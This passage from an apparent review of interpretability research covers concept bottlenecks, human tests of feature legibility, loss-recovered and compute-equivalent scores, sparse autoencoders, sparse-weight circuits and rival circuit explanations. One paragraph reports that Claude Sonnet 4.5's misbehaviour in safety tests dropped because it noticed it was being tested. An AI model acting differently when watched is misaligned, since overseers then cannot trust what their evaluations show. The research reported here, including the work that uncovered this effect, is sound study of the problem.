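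Even the local scores often came from the wrong part of the bird. In the 33-pixel version trained on majority-vote answers, the strongest response was close to the right spot for 80% of the head concepts tested but only 18% of the body concepts. The head is a good clue to the species, and the network had used it to score wings and tails too, so a person can't tell from a high "black wing" score whether it came from the wing or the head. Training on the answers for individual pictures instead changed the figures to 59% for head concepts and 46% for body concepts.

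Saralajew and colleagues accept that some leakage can be useful, because a model with an incomplete list of concepts may need extra information to be accurate. That is a good reason to allow leakage in a working product, but accuracy that depends on it isn't evidence of how much the named concepts capture.

### Random words as concepts

Many recent bottlenecks compute each concept score as a weighted sum of an unrestricted network's features *z*, then compute the label from weighted sums of the scores. Two steps of this kind are equivalent to one:

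$$W_f\,(W_c\,z)=(W_f W_c)\,z$$

Suppose the features *z* are two numbers, *a* and *b*, and the two concepts are *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Whatever the concepts are called, half their sum is *a* and half their difference is *b*, so the classifier can recover the original features exactly. Tapli and colleagues tested this kind of bottleneck on 100 ImageNet classes, using random strings of letters as concepts and then terms from Roman law. Accuracy stayed above 85%. When they added a non-linear step, which prevents the concept calculation and the classification from merging into one, irrelevant concepts lowered accuracy by about 25 points. The names then mattered, but the model still classified roughly 60% of images correctly with meaningless concepts, compared with 1% for guessing.

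The number of concepts also matters. Yan and colleagues found that 512 random words or short phrases classified the CUB birds as well as 512 attributes from GPT-3. Their version of CLIP describes each picture with 512 numbers, so 512 sufficiently different phrases can preserve nearly all of that information. With only 64 phrases, the random ones did much worse. The team also searched for a small set of informative attributes and reached 60.3% accuracy with 32 of them, about 5 points below the 65.2% they reached with 312. Both results still relied on soft scores.

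De Santis and colleagues limited the number of concepts per decision partly for this reason. On birds, their named concepts beat random words when three to five concepts explained a decision, but not when ten did. Even with three to five, random words did far better than chance. The 3-point loss for birds in the table is therefore more credible than the figures without a limit, but it may still be too low.

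Meaningless words have also worked as well as descriptions in a system without a bottleneck. CLIP can classify pictures with no further training by comparing each picture with a phrase for every class, such as "a photo of a waffle". Other researchers had added descriptions from GPT-3, such as "which has a round shape", and averaged the results over several descriptions, which raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks from 57.3% to 58.6%. Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Waffling around for Performance*, replaced the descriptions with random words and characters and also got 58.6%, so the gain may not have come from the descriptions telling CLIP what to look for.

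The class name stayed in every phrase, so this doesn't show that CLIP ignores meaning. When Roth and colleagues gave each class the descriptions written for another, accuracy fell to 55.0%. Adding a broad category such as "food" to the random words raised accuracy to 59.5%. Most of the original improvement seems to have come from averaging over many versions of the phrase. The content of the GPT-3 descriptions contributed little, although they looked like an explanation of how the system recognised a waffle.

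### Whether people can predict what a feature does

A concept bottleneck tests only a particular list of named concepts, so a poor result may only mean that the list is poor. Another approach is to test whether people can predict the features a network already has.

In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) showed people pictures that strongly activate one unit of a network and pictures that barely activate it, then asked them which of two new pictures activates the unit more. They tested 767 units in nine networks and collected more than 130,000 answers, about 76,000 of which passed all the quality checks. The networks had between 7 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about a million and 400 million pictures.

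People chose correctly about 80% of the time, with little variation between networks, although the networks' accuracy on ImageNet ranged from about 60% to 85%. No network was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, the 2014 contest winner. People did worse when the examples were artificial images generated to activate the unit, and there were signs that they did worst on the more accurate networks.

The 80% figure also makes the units look more predictable than they are, because the new pictures were the most extreme available. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme pictures for two of the networks, people's accuracy dropped sharply.

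Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, found another problem with the test. They repeated it for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with pictures from the middle of the range, which give almost no information about the unit. People should have scored 50%, but they scored 60.0% for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a vision transformer, presumably by ruling out the picture that looked like the weakly activating examples. In the original study, the ResNet-50 scored higher than the transformer, 83% to 80%, but the transformer's score is further above its new baseline.

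Colin and colleagues therefore designed two tests without a choice between pictures. They applied them to six vision transformers. Two of these, ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, had learned from labelled pictures, which is called supervised training. The other four are foundation models, trained on broad collections of data for use in many tasks. DINOv2 and DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, and CLIP and SigLIP from pictures with captions. The procedure was the same for each model:

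1. Train a sparse autoencoder on the model's final features. This gave 3,840 features for ViT-S and 7,680 for each of the others.
2. Take 559 ImageNet pictures of different kinds of thing. For each picture, select the three features that mattered most to the model's classification.
3. Show a participant nine photographs that strongly activate one feature, with heat maps of where it responds, and an artificial image made to activate it.
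4. Ask the participant either to click where the feature will respond in a new photograph or to describe the feature in a few words.

The analysis used about 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks. The score for a click depends on *p*, the share of the new picture where the feature's response is no stronger than at the clicked point. Features that respond everywhere would be easy to hit by luck, so the formula compares *p* with *p*<sub>μ</sub>, the same share for a point with an average response:

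$$s=\begin{cases}0.5\,\dfrac{p}{p_\mu} & \text{if } p<p_\mu\\[2mm] 0.5+0.5\,\dfrac{p-p_\mu}{1-p_\mu} & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A click on a point with an average response scores 0.5. If an average response is stronger than the response in 70% of the picture, and the response at the clicked point is stronger than in 85% of it, the score is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15/0.30 = 0.75.

Colin and colleagues graded the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. They measured plausibility by using CLIP to score how well a description matched the parts of the photographs where the feature responded. Descriptions paired with unrelated pictures scored 0.19 on average, and the highest scores were about 0.35. They measured agreement by how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature were. Participants also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5.

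| Model | Training | Clicks (out of 100) | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Supervised | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | Pictures and captions | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | Pictures and captions | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

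All four foundation models scored below ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size, on clicks, plausibility and agreement. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features but worst at locating them, so confidence is a poor guide to whether someone understands a feature.

The supervised models may have had an advantage, because Colin and colleagues chose the features for their importance in classifying ImageNet pictures. A model trained to sort pictures into named categories could well have features that fit those categories more closely. Using CLIP to grade descriptions might also have distorted the results, but six other vision-language models gave similar scores.

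The best predictor of the click scores and of plausibility was how concentrated a feature's response was. Its correlation with the click scores was 0.91, where 1 would mean the two rankings of the models matched exactly. A feature that responds across half the picture gives a viewer no obvious place to look. DINOv3's training explicitly encourages local features, and its click score was almost 9 points higher than DINOv2's. Agreement correlated slightly more strongly with how closely a model's similarities between broad kinds of thing match people's judgements (0.85) than with concentration (0.82). Colin and colleagues also suggest that foundation models may have developed "superhuman" features, which would resemble the patterns people cannot perceive, but they did not test this.

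### From accuracy to legibility

If features became harder to understand as networks improved, a large accuracy gap would suggest that the better system is hard to describe. Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between their measures of how understandable features are and performance on any of three visual tasks, and they conclude that the two are largely independent. Six models are too few to establish that, because a correlation among six has to be stronger than about 0.8, in either direction, to be significant. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and click scores was −0.48, which is consistent with features becoming moderately harder to understand as accuracy rises.

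Comparisons between individual models are more persuasive. DINOv2 and SigLIP are about as accurate as CLIP on ImageNet, but people were about 8 points worse at locating their features. Zimmermann and colleagues found the reverse pattern. Their networks differed widely in accuracy, but people could predict the networks' units about equally well from photographs. Together, the studies show that a more accurate network need not have less legible features, so an accuracy gap is a poor measure of how much of the better system people can't describe. Neither study tested hand-engineered features, so they don't show how much legibility the field lost when it gave those up.

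## How rebuilt models are scored, and how they have done

Researchers can test an account of part of a network by putting the account in the part's place and measuring the damage. The usual score is loss recovered, the share of the damage done by ablating a part that a rebuilt version undoes:

$$\text{loss recovered}=\frac{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{rebuilt}}}{L_{\text{ablated}}-L_{\text{original}}}$$

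Most of these tests use language models, which read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and give a probability to every possible next token. The loss is the same cross-entropy as in image classification, averaged over the tokens of a text. Suppose a model has a loss of 2.0, ablating one layer raises it to 6.0, and putting a rebuilt layer in its place lowers it to 2.4. The rebuilt layer removes 3.6 of the 4.0 increase, so the loss recovered is 90%. A score of zero means the rebuilt layer is no better than ablating the layer, and a negative score means it is worse.

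The score depends on how much the ablation raises the loss. If the researchers had set the layer's output to its average instead of zero, the loss might have risen only to 3.0. The same rebuilt layer would then have scored (3.0 − 2.4)/(3.0 − 2.0) = 60%.

### From loss to training compute

A score of 90% sounds nearly complete, but the last small reductions in a language model's loss take most of the computing power. The compute-equivalent takes account of this. It is the training compute at which an ordinary model would perform as well as the rebuilt one. Suppose that loss falls as compute *C* to the power −0.05, and that enough compute could bring it as close to zero as anyone liked. Then

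$$\frac{C_{\text{rebuilt}}}{C_{\text{original}}}=\left(\frac{2.4}{2.0}\right)^{-1/0.05}=1.2^{-20}\approx\frac{1}{38}$$

The rebuilt model is only as good as one trained with less than 3% of the compute. The table gives the same calculation for higher scores.

| Loss recovered | Loss | Share of the original compute |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.40 | 2.6% |
| 95% | 2.20 | 15% |
| 98% | 2.08 | 46% |
| 99% | 2.04 | 67% |
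| 99.7% | 2.012 | 89% |

These numbers are only illustrative. Real curves level off above zero because part of any text is unpredictable, and the conversion depends on where they level off and how steep they are.

### Fisher vectors as an explanation of AlexNet

The same scoring gives an odd result for the ImageNet contest. Xerox's system of Fisher vectors and linear SVMs, which won in 2011, would score 89% as an explanation of the convolutional network that won in 2012. Xerox's system had a top-5 accuracy of 74.2%, the network had 83.6%, and guessing five of the 1,000 categories would give 0.5%, so the share of the network's accuracy above chance that the system recovers is (74.2 − 0.5)/(83.6 − 0.5) = 89%. Tokyo's Fisher vectors, which were scored on the same 2012 test as the network, recover 88%.

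Neither system describes anything in the network's later layers, and Xerox built its entry before the network existed. Both score well because the scores are measured from random guessing, which has very low accuracy. A stricter baseline lowers the scores considerably. A linear classifier on fixed wavelets reaches about 44.7% on ImageNet, and with that as the baseline, Tokyo's system recovers only about 75% of the network's additional accuracy, although this comparison mixes results from two sets of test photographs.

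### The 2023 dialogue

Interpretability researchers disagree about how high a score has to be. The fullest exchange is *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a December 2023 dialogue between Neel Nanda, who runs an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, and the AI safety researchers Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris. Mechanistic interpretability here means reverse-engineering a network from its small parts up.

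Greenblatt and Shlegeris made the same point about language models that Fisher vectors illustrate for vision. On a scale that runs from a model with some part set to its average up to GPT-4, GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with 124 million weights, is already most of the way to the top. An explanation of GPT-4 could therefore score very well without covering anything that makes GPT-4 better than GPT-2. They wanted researchers to look up how much training compute an ordinary model needs to match the rebuilt model's loss. They roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 performs no better than GPT-3.5 if it recovers less than 98% of the loss difference between GPT-4 and a model that uses only the frequencies of words or word pairs. Greenblatt put the necessary score for large models at about 99%.

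Nanda called the comparison with GPT-3.5 "a compelling point" but was not convinced that anyone needs 99%. He thought an explanation can be useful if it covers an important part of what a model does, or just the gist. He expected models to consist of many dull rules of thumb that interact in messy ways, so reaching 99% would be extraordinary. He accepted such a high standard for one purpose, listing every feature in a model to rule out a deceptive one, which would need something like 99.9%.

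Nanda also argued that GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 is uneven. He thought that much of the difference that matters for safety comes from a few crucial places where GPT-4 is right and GPT-3.5 is wrong, and he cited research on much smaller models in which the larger ones had almost no loss on more tokens. This unevenness matters for the score. If two models differ on only 20 tokens of a 1,000-token text, and the weaker model's loss is higher by 2 on each of those, the average difference is 0.04, which on the scale used above separates a score of 99% from 100%. An explanation that gets everything right except those 20 tokens scores 99%. An explanation that gets those 20 right but loses the same amount elsewhere also scores 99%, even though only this one explains what is special about the better model.

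The example supports Nanda's view that an incomplete explanation may contain the important part. It also supports the sceptics' reply that no one can tell from the score whether it does.

Nanda then suggested scoring an explanation by how much of the difference between GPT-2 and GPT-4 it covers. The sceptics replied that this only rescales the old score. If GPT-2 small scores 95% on the old scale, an explanation that scores 97% covers two fifths of the difference, and people still have to decide whether two fifths is enough. A more promising proposal was to pick a task that small models can't do at all, such as difficult multiple-choice questions, and look for a small part of a large model that preserves 80% of the large model's advantage over small ones. The sceptics expected this to fail but thought it well worth trying.

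The scores available at the time were far below 99%, even for individual parts that researchers had studied closely. One was an attention head in GPT-2 small. (Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.) This head mostly does copy suppression, which means it lowers the probability of a word that the model was about to repeat from earlier in the text. Keeping only that behaviour preserved 77% of the head's effect on the loss, and a more specific account preserved 30 to 40%. Induction heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict whatever followed it. The participants guessed that replacing such a head with a short program that follows this rule would recover only 10 to 20%.

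Greenblatt also tried to express the target in "bits". On this measure, people understand 90% of a model if their explanation would let them build one as good as the original would have been with 90% of its training compute. He thought the handwritten curve detectors, at about 50% of the loss, probably accounted for well under 10% of the bits. He also estimated that an adequate explanation could be at most about 1,000 times shorter than the model. For a model with a trillion weights, that means at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. Reading it at 250 words a minute for 40 hours a week would take more than three years.

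In the comments on *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, the researcher John Wentworth agreed that 99% was a reasonable everyday standard and said that people should keep studying whatever their explanation does not cover until they reach it. Rohin Shah answered that researchers had tried this, but to reach 99% with the methods of the time, they had to include so much of the network that the explanation was no longer small. Shah suspected that the networks really are that messy, while Wentworth blamed primitive methods. The old disagreement about HOG detectors was similar, since their performance ceiling could have come from the features or from the way people used them.

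### An autoencoder inside GPT-4

Six months later, *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) reported a compute-equivalent for a leading model, GPT-4. The team trained a sparse autoencoder with 16 million features five sixths of the way through the network, on GPT-4's residual stream, which is like that of the vision transformers. They then ran GPT-4 with the autoencoder's approximation in place of the original numbers.

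The loss recovered was 98.2%, but the compute-equivalent was only 10% of the compute OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. Setting the residual stream to zero erases everything the earlier layers have computed, so even a poor approximation looks good by comparison. On the invented curve above, the two figures would be consistent if zeroing raised the loss to about 15.6, compared with 11.5 for a model that gave each of 100,000 tokens the same probability.

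Even the 10% figure doesn't measure how much of GPT-4 people could describe, because trained networks still computed the features, as in the vision transformer study. OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT‑4* (2024) reports that many features were hard to interpret and that a full map of a leading model might take billions or trillions of features. A full map still wouldn't show how the model computes each feature or what later layers do with it.

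Gao and colleagues ran a test on GPT-2 small that does start from explanations. For each feature, a program took texts that activate it and trimmed each one to the shortest ending that still did. The program then checked which tokens in that ending could be anything, which gave a pattern such as "don't stop" with a gap for the first word. The team computed the features from these patterns alone, fed them back into the model and measured the loss. The patterns explained more of GPT-2 than pairs of neighbouring words do, and they worked better with larger autoencoders that use fewer features at a time. A person can check such patterns against a text by eye, but the patterns can express only very simple features.

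### Neurons simulated from written explanations

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, tried the same thing with explanations in English. They worked on Pythia 160M, a small language model whose developers saved copies of it at many points during training. They rebuilt one feed-forward block, a part of a layer that processes each token's numbers separately:

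1. Train a transcoder, a wider network that imitates the block. It has 32,768 features, of which it uses only 32 for any one token.
2. Have a language model look at texts that activate each feature and write a one-sentence explanation.
3. Give a second language model, Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, an explanation and a new text. Ask it to rate from 0 to 10 how active the feature should be on the last token.
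4. Adjust the ratings so that each feature is active about as often, and as strongly, as it really is.
5. Feed the adjusted ratings into the rest of the transcoder in place of the true values, and measure the loss.

Simulating every feature in this way gave about the same loss as setting the block's output to zero, so the loss recovered was close to zero. Replacing only a random subset of the features was worse than zeroing the output, and replacing only the best-explained features was only slightly better.

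Most of the problem came from inactive features that Llama, using the explanations, rated as active. If Llama recognised 99% of the inactive features, it would still switch on more than 300 of them for each token, ten times as many as are actually active. It recognised only about 80%, which produced more than 6,000 false alarms per token. Step 4 removes most of these, but also many of the correct ratings. An explanation such as "words about stopping" may fit every example that its author saw but give far too little information about when the feature is inactive.

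The result has a few weaknesses as evidence about what language can describe. The explanations were single sentences, and a fairly small model had to apply them. Step 4 also had too little data. A typical feature is active on about one token in 1,000, so the 10,000 texts used to adjust the ratings held only about ten real examples of it. When Paulo and Belrose adjusted the ratings to the true distribution instead of an estimate, the rebuilt model did beat zeroing. They expected ten times as many texts to give nearly the same result, but 10,000 had already required 327 million ratings.

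Length was less of a limit than it might seem. At 15 words each, the 32,768 explanations total about half a million words for a block with fewer than 5 million weights. That is far more text per weight than Greenblatt's 200,000 pages for a trillion weights. But the explanations were poorly written for this purpose, because each described a feature by itself without distinguishing it from similar features. To fix this, Paulo and Belrose suggest writing explanations from pairs of very similar features.

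Their compute figures also show a problem with the compute-equivalent. Since Pythia's size is fixed, a saved copy trained on a given share of the training data has used the same share of the training compute.

| Model | Change | Loss recovered | Share of training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Autoencoder on the residual stream | 98.2% | 10% |
| Pythia 160M | Autoencoder on the residual stream | – | about 10% |
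| Pythia 160M | Transcoder in place of one block | – | about 25% |
| Pythia 160M | The same, with all features simulated from explanations | about 0% | 10–15% |
| Pythia 160M | Block's output set to zero | 0% | about the same |

GPT-4 with its autoencoder and Pythia with its useless explanations have nearly the same compute-equivalent, although GPT-4 recovered 98.2% of the loss and Pythia almost none. A feed-forward block only adds to the residual stream, so the model works fairly well without one block, and a rebuilt block that contributes nothing still leaves a compute-equivalent of 10 to 15%. The compute-equivalent corrects for a baseline that is too easy to beat, but it also includes the contribution of everything the researchers left unchanged. A reader needs both the compute-equivalent and the share of loss recovered, and needs to know how much of the model the rebuild replaced.

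### Two responses to the low scores

Nanda's position changed after the dialogue. The podcast host Rob Wiblin, who interviewed him in July 2025, summarized the change as a move from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". In December, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Nanda's team had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. The team now picks concrete tasks relevant to the safety of advanced AI and uses whichever method works, starting with the simplest.

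The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found designs that recovered more of the loss with the same number of active features. They came to doubt that this meant much. A perfect score would be wonderful but seemed unrealistic, and nobody could say what a somewhat smaller error allowed people to do. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda said he had not learned much in the first half of that year. The team learned more by trying autoencoders on tasks. The autoencoders were good at finding unexpected things inside a model, but usually did worse than simpler methods when researchers already knew what they were looking for.

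The team cites work at Anthropic on Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an example of useful partial understanding. The model's rate of misbehaviour in safety tests had dropped to 0% because it had become good at noticing that it was being tested. Researchers used a single pair of contrasting prompts to find a direction in its internal activity linked to noticing tests. When they subtracted that direction, the measured rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They did this without rebuilding anything, and their understanding of the model would have scored close to zero on any of the tests described in this section.

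Google DeepMind now agrees with much of what the sceptics said in 2023, and its post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* credits Greenblatt and Shlegeris among the people who made its points earlier. The team describes networks as having some legible structure, which drives the main features of their behaviour, and a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also matter for performance. It thinks the successes so far come from the legible structure, and that researchers have made hardly any progress on the tail. But where Greenblatt wanted a stricter score, the team wants to judge even ambitious reverse-engineering by what it can do on tasks, and the post rejects reducing an autoencoder's error as a goal. According to a comment on the post, Shlegeris wrote around the same time that he mostly thinks about "relatively cheap interventions that AI companies could implement".

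Leo Gao, who led the autoencoder work at OpenAI, took the other side a few days later in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (Gao, 2025), which defends the aim of fully understanding how networks work. He argued that a safety approach is more likely to keep working on future systems if people know why it works. He also thinks rebuild-and-compare tests give researchers the feedback they need. One of the tests he recommends is essentially Paulo and Belrose's, in which researchers replace a model's activity with activity simulated from explanations and check that performance holds up.

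Gao says that every existing method scores "precisely zero" on the strictest tests anyone can think of, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He sees this as a reason to keep going, since a test that nobody has come close to passing leaves plenty of room for measurable progress. His next target, modest by current standards, is a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, a model from 2018.

One commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objected that the goal is unattainable if it means that a person can answer any question about a model. The world is very detailed, the commenter argued, AI systems absorb much of that detail, and no human can hold it all. Looking up the relevant part wouldn't help, because the person would have to know that nothing elsewhere in the model changes the answer. This is the "too many features" explanation applied to language models. *Scalable End-to-End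 Interpretability*, another reply from the same month, argues that both camps are right about something important and that both miss something.

### Replacement models

Anthropic's 2025 work on circuit tracing lies between the two camps. It uses a replacement model, which is a copy of a language model in which trained networks with sparse features replace the feed-forward blocks. *Circuit tracing* means following which features in this model activate which others as it produces an answer. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes the general recipe, in which a program labels each feature by summarising the inputs that activate it, and people then read an explanation of an answer from the labels of the active features.

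This approach has worked on much larger models than anyone has rebuilt by hand, and it has led to discoveries. DeepMind's team credits it with showing that a language model can plan ahead without being told to. Gao thinks it gives up some rigour in exchange for working on leading models. A good match between the replacement model and the original shows that the trained features carry the right information. The labels play no part in the computation, so the match could be perfect even if every label were wrong. Paulo and Belrose tested whether labels carry the right information too, and found that theirs did not.

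### Networks trained with few connections

OpenAI's team instead changed the network itself. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron then has only a few connections, so it is less able to mix unrelated things.

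The tests used 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether to end a piece of quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program searched for the smallest circuit that could do it while every other part of the model stayed fixed at its average value. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. Circuits in the sparse models had about a sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary models with the same overall loss. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance on the task.

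The circuit for quotation marks has nine connections. One early neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the quoted text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes one or two square brackets at the end of a Python list. It detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the tokens so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a nested list, meaning a list inside a list. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1. After ten tokens, a nested list with two opening brackets has an average of 0.2, and a flat list with one has an average of 0.1. After 40 tokens, the nested list's average has fallen to 0.05, below the flat list's average at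 ten tokens. If this description is right, the model should mistake long nested lists for flat ones, and Gao and colleagues found that it does. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

The team used a readable description to predict an error that nobody had seen, and the prediction held for both the isolated circuit and the whole model. This is a better result than a high loss-recovered score would have been.

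The circuits are a small and favourable sample, though. The team chose three that looked simple and interpreted them by hand, which took about a day each. The circuits consist of the model's own weights with everything else frozen, so nobody rebuilt them from the descriptions. Gao also says that random neurons and connections from the whole model are generally much harder to interpret than those in the circuits.

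The method also brings back an accuracy gap. For a model of a given total size, removing more weights makes its circuits simpler but its code predictions worse. Larger models do better on both measures, but the team could not go beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights while keeping the circuits simple. They describe such models as extremely inefficient to train and run, and unlikely ever to match leading models. These networks are easier to read partly because the training constraints ruled out solutions that would have performed better.

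To study an existing ordinary model, the team trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the two at every layer. The training rewards the pair for giving the original answers when a computation starts in one model and continues in the other. If this worked well, the sparse model would be a readable replacement for the ordinary one, but the results so far are preliminary.

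### Results from 2026

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models can be explained one at a time. The same is not true of ordinary models, including a small Pythia model used for comparison. The result partly answers the complaint about hand-picked circuits, because the weights come from the whole model. It doesn't yet show that anyone could combine the explanations into a working model.

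In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) argues that even ordinary models are simpler than they look. By the usual count, one prediction depends on between 3,000 and 200,000 components, each a single neuron in a feed-forward block or a single channel of an attention head. Oskin points out that many of these push against the predicted token, and that most of the pushes cancel. Suppose the components push towards a token with a total strength of 80 and against it with 70. The usual count is the number of components needed to make up most of the 150. Oskin instead counts how many are needed to make up most of the difference of 10, which may take only a few strong ones.

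In a model with the same design as GPT-2 small, 53 components accounted for 90% of a typical prediction by this count, but eight were enough to produce it. When Oskin kept those eight and set every other component at that position in the text to zero, the model still gave the same token. Keeping eight random components instead never gave the same token in 115 attempts. Across 12 models from other developers, with up to 7 billion weights, between two and 16 components were enough.

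These numbers are much smaller than the 2023 dialogue would suggest, but the test is also easier. The model only has to rank the same token first, and that token's probability can change a lot without affecting the result. The components at all earlier positions keep working normally and supply the eight with their inputs. When Oskin traced those inputs back to the start, a prediction drew on 1 to 3% of the model. In GPT-2 small, that is roughly 460 to 1,400 of about 46,000 components.

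Each prediction also has its own set, so a description of the whole model would have to cover every set. Oskin could name what a component contributes to the output for close to half of every model. The inputs were harder to name, as only a little over a quarter of what drives a typical neuron comes from recognisable categories of tokens. The rest comes from concepts formed inside the model that have no name in its vocabulary, though some fall into grammatical categories when sorted by which earlier component supplies them.

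## Whether a matching rebuild shows understanding

A rebuild-and-compare test can pass a rebuilt part when nobody understands the original, and it can fail one whose author understood the original fairly well. Both errors happen, so neither a high nor a low loss-recovered score shows reliably how much people understand.

The simplest way to match a network closely without understanding it is to train a second network to imitate it. Researchers can rule this out by accepting only replacements that a person wrote from a readable description. But a program written this way can still get the right answers by a different method from the network's.

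### Many explanations for one small network

The function XOR takes two inputs, *a* and *b*, each 0 or 1, and outputs 1 if exactly one of them is 1. Programs can compute it in several ways. Program 1 works out "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", and outputs 1 if the first is 1 and the second is 0. Program 2 works out "*a* but not *b*" and "*b* but not *a*", and outputs 1 if either is 1.

| *a* | *b* | *a* or *b* | *a* and *b* | *a* but not *b* | *b* but not *a* | XOR |
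|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both programs are always right, so comparing outputs can't show which one a network uses.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute XOR. The network was small enough for them to search for explanations almost exhaustively. They found 85 circuits, meaning parts of the network that still compute XOR perfectly when the rest is removed. On average, they could read each circuit's neurons as logical steps, such as "and" or "or", in about 536 ways that fitted the neurons' actual values. The network therefore had more than 45,000 explanations, most of them incompatible with one another.

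The number of explanations grew quickly with the size of the network. The median was 38 with two neurons per hidden layer and 910,000 with five. The number fell when the network had to compute several functions at once, probably because this left fewer spare neurons. Preferring the simplest explanation did not reduce the number to one. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

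The same thing probably happens in large networks. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can reproduce the same behaviour. A network has so many possible subsets of connections that some of them add up to almost the same result.

How much this matters depends on whether the different circuits do different things. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) studied five Pythia language models on a copying task, in which a model that has seen A B C D must continue a later A B C with D. A search program extracted separate circuits for common and rare tokens, 75 in total, and these looked different. But connections found only with rare tokens also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In all but the smallest model, a core of connections shared by most circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and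 colleagues conclude that the program picks one of many interchangeable circuits, so one can learn little about how the model works from their differences.

When *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices that analysts make, such as how to measure a circuit's performance, it instead found circuits that were not interchangeable. A researcher who has found one circuit therefore can't assume that the others are harmless variants of it.

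How a match is measured can also produce a false pass. Many studies keep every outgoing connection from the parts in a circuit, including those the explanation leaves out. Makou and colleagues found that this can make a circuit look up to 85 percentage points more accurate than it does with only the chosen connections.

### Matches that break down on new data

A simplified model can also match the original on familiar data but differ from it elsewhere. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) trained small language models on sequences of brackets, in which every opening bracket needs a matching closing one. The sequences used 20 types of bracket, nested up to ten deep. An attention head in the model finds the right opening bracket by comparing lists of numbers, and the researchers reduced these lists to their few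 strongest patterns.

With only four patterns, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar arrangements of brackets. On arrangements that were not in the training data, the original was still almost always right, but the simplified model often disagreed with it. Someone who relied on the simplified model would have underestimated what the original could do.

Another simplification, which made the attention head attend only to the best-matching token instead of a weighted mixture of tokens, led to the opposite mistake. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements but did slightly better on brackets nested more deeply than in training, so it would have hidden a weakness in the original.

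The results were similar, though less regular, for models trained to continue programs written in Java. Simplified attention heads agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. One head helped copy words from earlier in a program. With this head simplified, the model matched the original model's prediction for 75% of repeated words in Java and as few as 61% in another language. Deeper nesting in Java made no clear difference, so it isn't always obvious which new data will reveal a problem.

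One likely cause is that simplification keeps the patterns that vary most in familiar data and may drop a weaker one that matters for an unusual case. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) describes a network that had learned an easy feature and a hard one. Keeping only the two strongest components of the network's internal activity preserved the easy feature perfectly, but accuracy on the hard feature stayed at chance until the researchers kept at least four.

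### Swapping values between inputs

Stricter tests check the intermediate steps as well as the final answer. An interchange intervention does this by moving an internal value from one input to another:

1. Run the network on a base input.
2. Run it on a different input, the source, and record the value of one internal part.
3. Run the base input again with that part set to its value from the source.
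4. Make the same swap in the proposed program, and check whether the program and the network now give the same output.

*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) used this test on networks that judge how the meanings of two sentences are related. The test is based on a theory called causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the goal as finding algorithms that people can understand and that faithfully simplify the network.

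Suppose an XOR network has one neuron for each of the four middle columns of the table, but computes its output only from "*a* or *b*" and "*a* and *b*", so it runs program 1. Someone who looks only at the neurons will find the steps of both programs, and both programs predict every output correctly.

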